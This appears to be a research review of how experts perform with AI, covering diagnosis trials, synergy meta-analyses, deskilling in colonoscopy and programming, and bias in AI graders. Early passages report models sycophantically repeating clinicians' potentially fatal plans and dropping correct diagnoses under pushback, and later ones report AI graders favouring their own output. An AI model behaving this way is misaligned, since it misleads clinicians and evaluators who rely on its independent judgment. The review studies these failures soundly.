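When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o, the model used in many of the medical trials, had the largest drop, at 29.8 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected. The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often when the clinician had listed it, although some may have just copied it.

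The models also repeated dangerous plans. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions at least once, and 30% of them in more than half of the runs. The clinician could then mistake the repetition of her own error for independent confirmation. Comparing her answers before and after the advice wouldn't reveal the problem, because both her answers and the AI's would be wrong. The case would look hard for both of them, even if the AI would have got it right without her suggestion.

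A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with each model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, and from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a right diagnosis 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time. The simulated clinician followed a script, whereas a real doctor might have noticed that the model was merely agreeing with her, or might have argued more persuasively.

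## Do experts with AI do better than the AI alone?

On average, experts with AI do not do better than the AI alone. They correct some of its mistakes but also reject some of its right answers. When the AI is better at the task than they are, they tend to lose more from the rejections than they gain from the corrections.

The broadest evidence comes from two statistical summaries by Vaccaro and colleagues. The first, from 2024, combined 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images or predict house prices. The second, from October 2026, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different experiments. The table gives effect sizes (g) with 95% confidence intervals.

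| | 2024 summary | 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also tested the AI alone |
| Human with AI against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both summaries, people with AI did better on average than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (synergy). If scores follow a bell curve, g = −0.35 puts the average person with AI at about the 36th percentile of the better party's scores. The intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so the figures don't show that generative AI has made synergy rarer.

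Comparing a human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone sets the bar slightly too high. Suppose a human and an AI are both right 70% of the time in the long run, but in one experiment luck gives them 68% and 73%. The pair then has to beat 73%, rather than 70%, to show synergy. This problem disappears when one of the two is clearly better.

### What went with better results?

In the 2024 summary, people and AI together did better than either alone when the human was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In the 2026 summary, people gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. These findings are consistent because a stronger AI helps people more but is also harder to beat. Suppose a junior lawyer finds 60% of the problems in a contract alone, an AI finds 90%, and the lawyer with the AI finds 80%. She gains 20 percentage points but still does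 10 points worse than the AI. With a weaker AI that finds only 50%, she might reach 65%, a smaller gain that counts as synergy because it is better than either result alone.

The AI's lead was largest in tasks that call for a decision, such as a diagnosis. When the task was to create something, people alone and AI alone scored about the same.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results on both measures when people and AI divided the work. For example, a lawyer might have an AI search a thousand contracts for a risky clause, then decide herself which ones to renegotiate. People improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers, and crowdworkers improved less than other participants.

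These patterns are exploratory. The researchers tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Controlled experiments would be needed to test whether dividing the work itself helps.

Results also varied widely between experiments. About 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. Small experiments reported larger gains over the human alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard check found no sign of missing studies, but it can't rule them out. Evidence of such a bias was weaker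 for the synergy results.

In the 2026 summary, AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, checked samples of the same size. Claude agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. The samples were small, and different models can make the same mistake.

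### The arithmetic of overruling an AI

Suppose an AI answers a question and a human can accept or overrule its answer. The AI is right with probability a. The human corrects a share d of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Compared with the AI alone, accuracy changes by

d(1 − a) − ba.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor corrects five of its ten errors. If she also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, she gains 5 cases and loses 1.8, so accuracy is 3.2 percentage points higher than with the AI alone. If she changes 10%, she loses 9 cases, and accuracy is 4 points lower than with the AI alone. A hospital that counted only the errors she corrected would miss this difference, because she corrects five either way.

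She breaks even when b = d(1 − a) ÷ a. For a doctor who always corrects half of the AI's errors, this limit falls quickly as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Errors she corrects, per 100 cases | Share of right answers she can spoil before doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 21% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The formula explains the accuracy of the doctors who used the dermatology AI, CORA, in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (d = 34%), but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right (b = 10%). Compared with CORA alone, they gained 4.2 percentage points and lost 9.1, so their accuracy was 82.6%. CORA made them more accurate, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

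The lung pathologists in the trial by Guo and colleagues had an even better AI, whose advice was right in 97.7% of readings. They answered wrongly in only about 7% of the readings where the AI was right, but correcting its few errors could gain them very little. Their accuracy with AI was 91.7%, 6 points below the AI's own.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so it gives a doctor no extra credit for catching the rare, very damaging ones.

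### Why do experts overrule the wrong answers?

An expert should overrule the AI only when she is more likely than the AI to be right about the case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists judge this. They first released the paper in July 2023, so the experiment is older than the 2026 version.

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They saw each X-ray either alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The order of these conditions was random in most of the experiment. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the clinical histories. The researchers compared all the answers with the combined opinion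 of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but did not become more accurate on average. Having the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. A formula that combined a radiologist's own estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

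There was no improvement on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, but did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also improved the judgments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident, usually correctly, that an abnormality was absent.

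Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers' best-fitting model of how they combined the two is roughly

log-odds reported = 0.88 × log-odds from own reading + 0.26 × evidence from the AI.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and on this scale separate pieces of evidence can be added together. An ideal radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that she had not already used.

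Suppose one patient in ten has fluid in the lungs. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also predicts 30%, based on the same shadow. If she has already accounted for everything the AI detected, she should stay at 30%. If she treated its prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would go up to 62%. With the weights in the formula, she would report about 40%. She trusts the AI less than she would trust an independent colleague, but she still changes her estimate when she has learned nothing new. If the AI had instead detected something she missed, she would change her estimate too little, because she would give its prediction the same low weight.

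Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI, given how radiologists actually use the AI and what their time costs. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence, a radiologist with AI would be the best choice for many more patients.

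Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the AI was an academic system from 2019 that gave only probabilities, and radiologists might make better use of one that explained its reasoning. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, although neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would. The specialists' combined opinion, which the researchers used as the right answer, can also be wrong, but the results were similar when they defined the right answer in other ways.

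### When the human and the AI make the same mistakes

Even perfect judgement about when to overrule an AI is of little use if the human is wrong in the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, show this with an invented hospital that gives 1,000 cases to clinicians and to an AI separately:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
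| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

Of 1,000 cases, the AI alone gets 925 right and the clinicians alone get 905 right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 985 right, missing only the 15 that both get wrong.

If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be

0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000 ≈ 7.

The actual number is about twice that, which suggests that some cases are hard for both. At the other extreme, all of the AI's 75 errors could be on cases that the clinicians also get wrong. The AI's accuracy would be the same, but the clinicians could not improve on it. A hospital that knows only the two accuracy figures can't tell these situations apart.

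Shared errors also limit d in the override formula, because a human who is also wrong will rarely correct the AI. The dermatology doctors' first answers were right in 52% of the cases where CORA was wrong, so d could hardly exceed 52%, and its actual value was 34%. In the lung trial, the limit on d was at most about a third.

There is some evidence on how much errors overlap in practice. In a 1986 experiment cited by Amoei and colleagues, 27 independently written versions of the same program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In mammography, growths that are hard for radiologists to diagnose also tend to be hard for AI. But a study of 2,133 written cases found that doctors' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a language model than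 another language model is, at least if she forms her opinion before seeing the model's.

Amoei and colleagues propose that before hospitals adopt an AI, they count how often it and a clinician make the same errors on the hospital's own cases. This would be hard to do. Suppose a hospital wanted evidence that shared errors were no more than 1.2 times the number expected by chance. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a clinician and an AI with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Shared errors are so rare that a small audit finds only a handful. The paper reports no new data, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count.

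### Could people learn when to overrule the AI?

People learn a colleague's weaknesses over months of working together, but in most experiments participants work with the AI for only an hour or two and are never told which answers were right. People who had a chance to learn when the AI errs might do better than the summaries suggest.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) makes this argument in a re-analysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 summary. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. The table compares people using AI with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, and gives 95% credible intervals, which are similar to confidence intervals.

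| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The difference was largest when the AI explained its answers, plausibly because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust. This may also be why explanations alone did not produce synergy in the 2024 summary. The 2026 summary's result for explanations was more favourable, but it measured gains over the human alone, which is an easier standard.

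The evidence is still weak. Both estimates for experiments with feedback are compatible with no synergy, and the one for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 comparisons. None of the experiments randomised whether people got feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. On the other hand, most papers reported only average scores over the whole session, including early tasks done before anyone had learned much. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had detailed data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had information that helped them tell when to trust it.

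Feedback at work is often slow or missing. If a radiologist dismisses the AI's warning about a shadow and the patient is later found to have cancer at another hospital, the radiologist may never hear about the mistake. She is more likely to find out about a false alarm, since further tests will show that nothing was wrong. Years of experience with an AI could then give her a distorted idea of when to trust it. Berger and colleagues note that feedback teaches people little when it is delayed or unreliable. A hospital that wants its doctors to learn would therefore probably have to collect the final diagnoses and share them with the doctors.

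An alternative is to collect the human's and the AI's answers separately and combine them with a formula. This way, the human contributes her knowledge without having to judge how far to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues say that synergy from such combinations is well documented, and the radiology experiment also supports this approach.

### How far ahead can the AI be?

The formula suggests experts will find it harder to add anything as AI improves. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* in which an AI system was far better than doctors at diagnosing simulated patients.

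*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then must ask questions and order tests before settling on one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case gives only the information requested. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. This test is harder than diagnosing from a vignette, which supplies the relevant facts.

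Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors who debate each step. One ranks the likely diagnoses, for example, while another looks for evidence against the favourite and a third objects to expensive tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results in *Science*, which include a second set of more typical emergency cases:

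| Correct diagnosis | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, physicians without references | 22% | 83% |
| Complex cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency cases | 47% | 80% |

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from stronger underlying models. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the simulated panel. Adding the panel raised the score to about 80% and cut the estimated cost of tests and visits by more than two thirds.

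The physicians were generalists working alone, but hospitals normally pass such complex cases to specialists or a team. The gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors who would treat these patients is therefore probably smaller. The journal's cases are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases to check for this, but newer models may have seen those too. The emergency cases are more representative of ordinary work, and the AI led there too, by 33 points.

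These figures compare the AI with physicians who did not use it, so they don't show how well the two would do together. But they can be used to estimate how selective a physician would have to be in overruling the AI. If her errors on the complex cases were independent of the AI's, the AI would be right and she would be wrong in 0.83 × 0.64 = 53% of cases, and the reverse would be true in 0.17 × 0.36 = 6%. For every case in which she could correct the AI, there would be nearly nine in which overruling it would replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one. On the emergency cases, the ratio would be between four and five to one. If the cases the AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for physicians, she would have even fewer chances to correct it.

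Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The researchers could also count how often the physicians and the AI make the same mistake.

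## Do professionals lose skill by working with AI?

It isn't yet clear whether established professionals lose skill by working with AI. After four Polish clinics introduced an AI for colonoscopies, their doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. A Norwegian trial found no clear change after doctors stopped using a similar AI. The evidence of harm is stronger for people learning something new. In a randomised trial, programmers who used AI while working with an unfamiliar tool understood the tool less well afterwards.

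### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

A doctor who does badly without her usual AI may have lost a skill she once had, which is called deskilling. If she trained with the AI from the start, she may never have acquired the skill. Or she may still have it but pay less attention because she is used to having a backup. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the term "never-skilling" for failing to acquire a skill in the first place, alongside "mis-skilling", in which people pick up the AI's mistakes.

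*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes detecting deskilling with a stepped-wedge trial, in which teams get AI in random order, and then testing everyone without it. Researchers could compare teams that have had AI for a year with teams still waiting for it, using similar cases in the same month. To detect never-skilling, they could randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI and then test all of them without it.

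Lower effort is hard to tell apart from lost skill because both lead to worse results. One way to distinguish them is to keep measuring performance after the AI is removed. Suppose a radiologist finds 85 of 100 fractures before she gets an AI, and only 78 without its help a year later. If she returns to 85 within a week of losing the AI for good, or as soon as she is offered a bonus, she had probably been paying less attention. If she needs months of practice, she had lost some skill. A formal exam could miss lower effort because people try harder when they know they are being tested.

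### Fewer growths found in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics were in a trial of the AI's benefits, so it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to give doctors time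 to get used to it. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for differences between patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four clinics. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall.

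Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and became less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when an AI was helping. But that experiment doesn't show how doctors look at the image later, without the AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. They think this is harmful only if hospitals let the doctors' unaided abilities lapse.

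### What else changed in those months?

The study compared examinations before and after the clinics introduced AI, but there was another important change in Poland at the time. On 1 January 2022, the country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI.

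The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. In the study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones, so a change in the mix of patients could matter a lot. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by splitting patients into two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

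The detection rate was also lower with the AI switched on. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the patients in the two periods were similar, the AI did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which could explain the lower rate without any loss of skill. The difference could also be due to chance.

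Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Chance may also explain some of the fall. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12 points, as one would expect if its first few months had been unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of about half.

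In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for high-quality studies to test whether the effect is real.

### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies without AI, then at least 100 with it, then at least 100 without it again, and together they did 5,013. Before the trial, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

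The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas. The odds ratios compare the last phase with the first.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

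The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and only while they were using it. Neither group's results after using the AI differed significantly from its results before.

Most of the rise in the inexperienced doctors' average, from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% in the last phase, came from a change in who did the examinations. The doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few examinations in the last phase, so the group would have reached about 35.8% even if every doctor had only repeated her original rate. The averages therefore overstate how much of their gain the doctors kept, which appears to be more than half. The odds ratio is close to 1 because it adjusts for which doctor did each examination.

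This trial was not randomised either. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and there was no control group that never had AI. This is a particular problem for the inexperienced doctors, whose first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They would normally have improved with practice over that time, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. The experienced doctors had less to learn, and their first and last phases were only about ten months apart. But there were just six of them, and their results varied widely. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%.

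### Do the two results conflict?

The table compares the Polish doctors with the experienced Norwegian ones.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Examinations with AI, per doctor | About 39, plus some that the study left out | About 181 |
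| When doctors worked without AI | On days when the AI was off, while they still used it on others | After they had given it up |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

For doctors who start at 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 means a fall to about 23%. The Norwegian interval therefore rules out a loss of more than about 5 percentage points, slightly less than the 6 points lost in Poland, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a loss of 2 to 5 points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, the odds ratios would still differ by at least this much about 7% of the time by chance.

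The comparison is approximate because the measures differ. If relying on AI makes doctors overlook tiny adenomas, the Polish measure would show it but the Norwegian one wouldn't. The Norwegian measure also depends on doctors' estimates of polyp size.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, so they may have been less alert on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors no longer had it, so any such effect may have worn off. If so, the Polish doctors had temporarily lowered their effort rather than lost skill. That seems more plausible than doctors with decades of experience forgetting how to spot adenomas after a few dozen examinations with AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skill because they never relied on the AI. It didn't improve their results, and some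 found its sound signal disturbing.

A third study casts some doubt on the timing explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Like the Polish doctors, they worked with and without AI during the same period. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. But doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group without access to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that developers of the AI were on the research team.

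There is therefore very little direct evidence about established experts. These three studies cover 85 doctors, including the seven inexperienced Norwegians, and a single visual task. None randomised which doctors got AI, or when. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Of the nine key studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* appraised, only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI.

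The colonoscopy results are weak evidence about lawyers or programmers, whose work depends less on spotting things on a screen. Some of METR's developers refused to work without AI, but that may be because they dislike working slowly rather than because they have lost skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, but Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

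### Programmers learning a new tool

Learners are easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without AI and test them the same day. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The trial therefore mainly tested whether people who can already program learn a new tool.

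The programmers had 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half of them could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group scored 50% on average and the control group 67%. This gap of 17 percentage points is 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm is fairly certain, but its size could be much smaller or larger. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the control group had run into more errors while working and had learned from fixing them alone.

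The AI group gained little in return. They finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished it.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the AI, and found six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
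|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

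The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the control group, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. Those who asked only about concepts also finished slightly sooner than the control group. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less if they use it to understand the work. But the groups were very small, and participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have already been more curious or better programmers, and might have done well anyway.

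The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last. With more practice, the AI group might have caught up. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chatbot did, because people can hand over the whole task without having to think about what to ask.

### Does the kind of help matter?

A school experiment provides better evidence that using AI can harm skill, because the researchers decided what kind of AI the students got. Bastani and colleagues (2025) let high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), after four 90-minute sessions, students with the ordinary version scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had not been given it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not score lower. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026)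 says only that the hint version largely mitigated the harm.

Some of the harm in such experiments may come from lower effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. Nachez, in *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices*, reports that people who had used the AI got 57% of these right, compared with 73% in the control group, and gave up nearly twice as often.

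Twelve problems are too few to make someone forget how to divide fractions. The AI group may have been less willing to make an effort after getting easy answers, or the control group may have benefited from practising on the first 12. The participants were also members of the public with little reason to care about fractions, whereas professionals need to do their work well to keep their jobs.

People can also do better with AI without learning anything that lasts. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 BCG consultants tried data science tasks, and those with AI did better. But Shen and Tamkin report that the consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had AI. The researchers who ran the trial compared this to taking off an exoskeleton. In contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support agents kept part of their improvement during AI outages,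 perhaps because they had used their assistant for months rather than for a few tasks.

Records of competitive programming also suggest that the effect depends on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had qualified for elite contests, perhaps because they used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The study did not randomise the use of AI, so weaker learners may have turned to it more often.

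In medical training, a trainee's results with AI can be mistaken for skill. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, found that trainees at an Austrian hospital detected adenomas in 42.9% of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 21.5% for earlier trainees without it. The researchers suggest that AI could let trainees work with less supervision, but they didn't test how the trainees performed after the AI was turned off. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures after training among doctors who had trained with AI. But they reviewed past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

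## How far can the measured effects be trusted?

Confidence intervals understate the uncertainty about AI's effect on expert work because they account only for chance. AI tends to look more useful than it is when graders like polished prose, workers overestimate their own gains, tasks are short, or results are published selectively. It looks less useful than it is when people keep the tasks that suit AI best out of a study, or when the control group secretly uses AI.

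### Do graders reward polish?

When researchers measure quality by graders' opinions, a chatbot's fluent style can raise scores above what the content deserves, as with the wrong recommendations that scored well in the BCG experiment.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the shoe assignments and told it to be harsh. The human graders scored the consultants with AI 30% to 34% higher than the control group, while GPT-4 scored them about 17% to 19% higher. This doesn't prove that the humans were too generous, because a percentage gain depends on the score the grader gives the control group. A rise of 1.2 points is 30% if that score is 4 but 20% if it is 6. GPT-4 was also grading text it had helped to write.

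AI graders often favour text written by AI. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by language models. Neither the human readers nor the AI grader was told who had written each story. The readers rated the AI stories significantly higher on two of 11 measures, and the AI grader did so on all 11. It gave every AI story full marks on six of the measures, including originality.

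For creativity, however, the AI grader's preference for the AI stories was slightly smaller than the readers' (0.10 points out of 5, compared with 0.11). The 0.10-point preference was statistically significant only because the AI grader's marks hardly varied. A bigger concern is that its marks for how surprising the human stories were had almost no correlation with the readers' marks (0.01).

AI graders can also favour their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared different models' rankings of the same answer:

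bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Telling the models who had written each answer reduced this bias only slightly.

Using a grader from another company may not remove the bias toward AI-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that AI graders prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that AI graders marked their own feedback to students higher than human experts did, and marked teaching assistants' feedback lower. It cites research suggesting that AI graders reward predictable wording, whichever model produced it. Length can also affect scores. Ansari and colleagues cite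 an experiment in which long answers still scored well after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

Hiding the author's name makes ratings more trustworthy, because the name itself can affect them. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), AI graders gave texts lower scores when they were labelled with an AI's name than with a person's. But graders can sometimes recognise AI text without a label. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists correctly picked out the one summary written by a human expert, from a set that also included summaries by three language models, in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with about 25% for random guessing. Recognising the human's summary didn't always make them prefer it, and one specialist found an AI summary more useful because it gave doses.

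Researchers can ask graders to guess which work involved AI, then check whether those guesses predict the marks. Adding a measure that doesn't depend on taste, such as the number of factual errors, is even safer.

### Can workers tell how much AI helps them?

Surveys are much cheaper than experiments, but they give larger estimates of AI's effects. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers for how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

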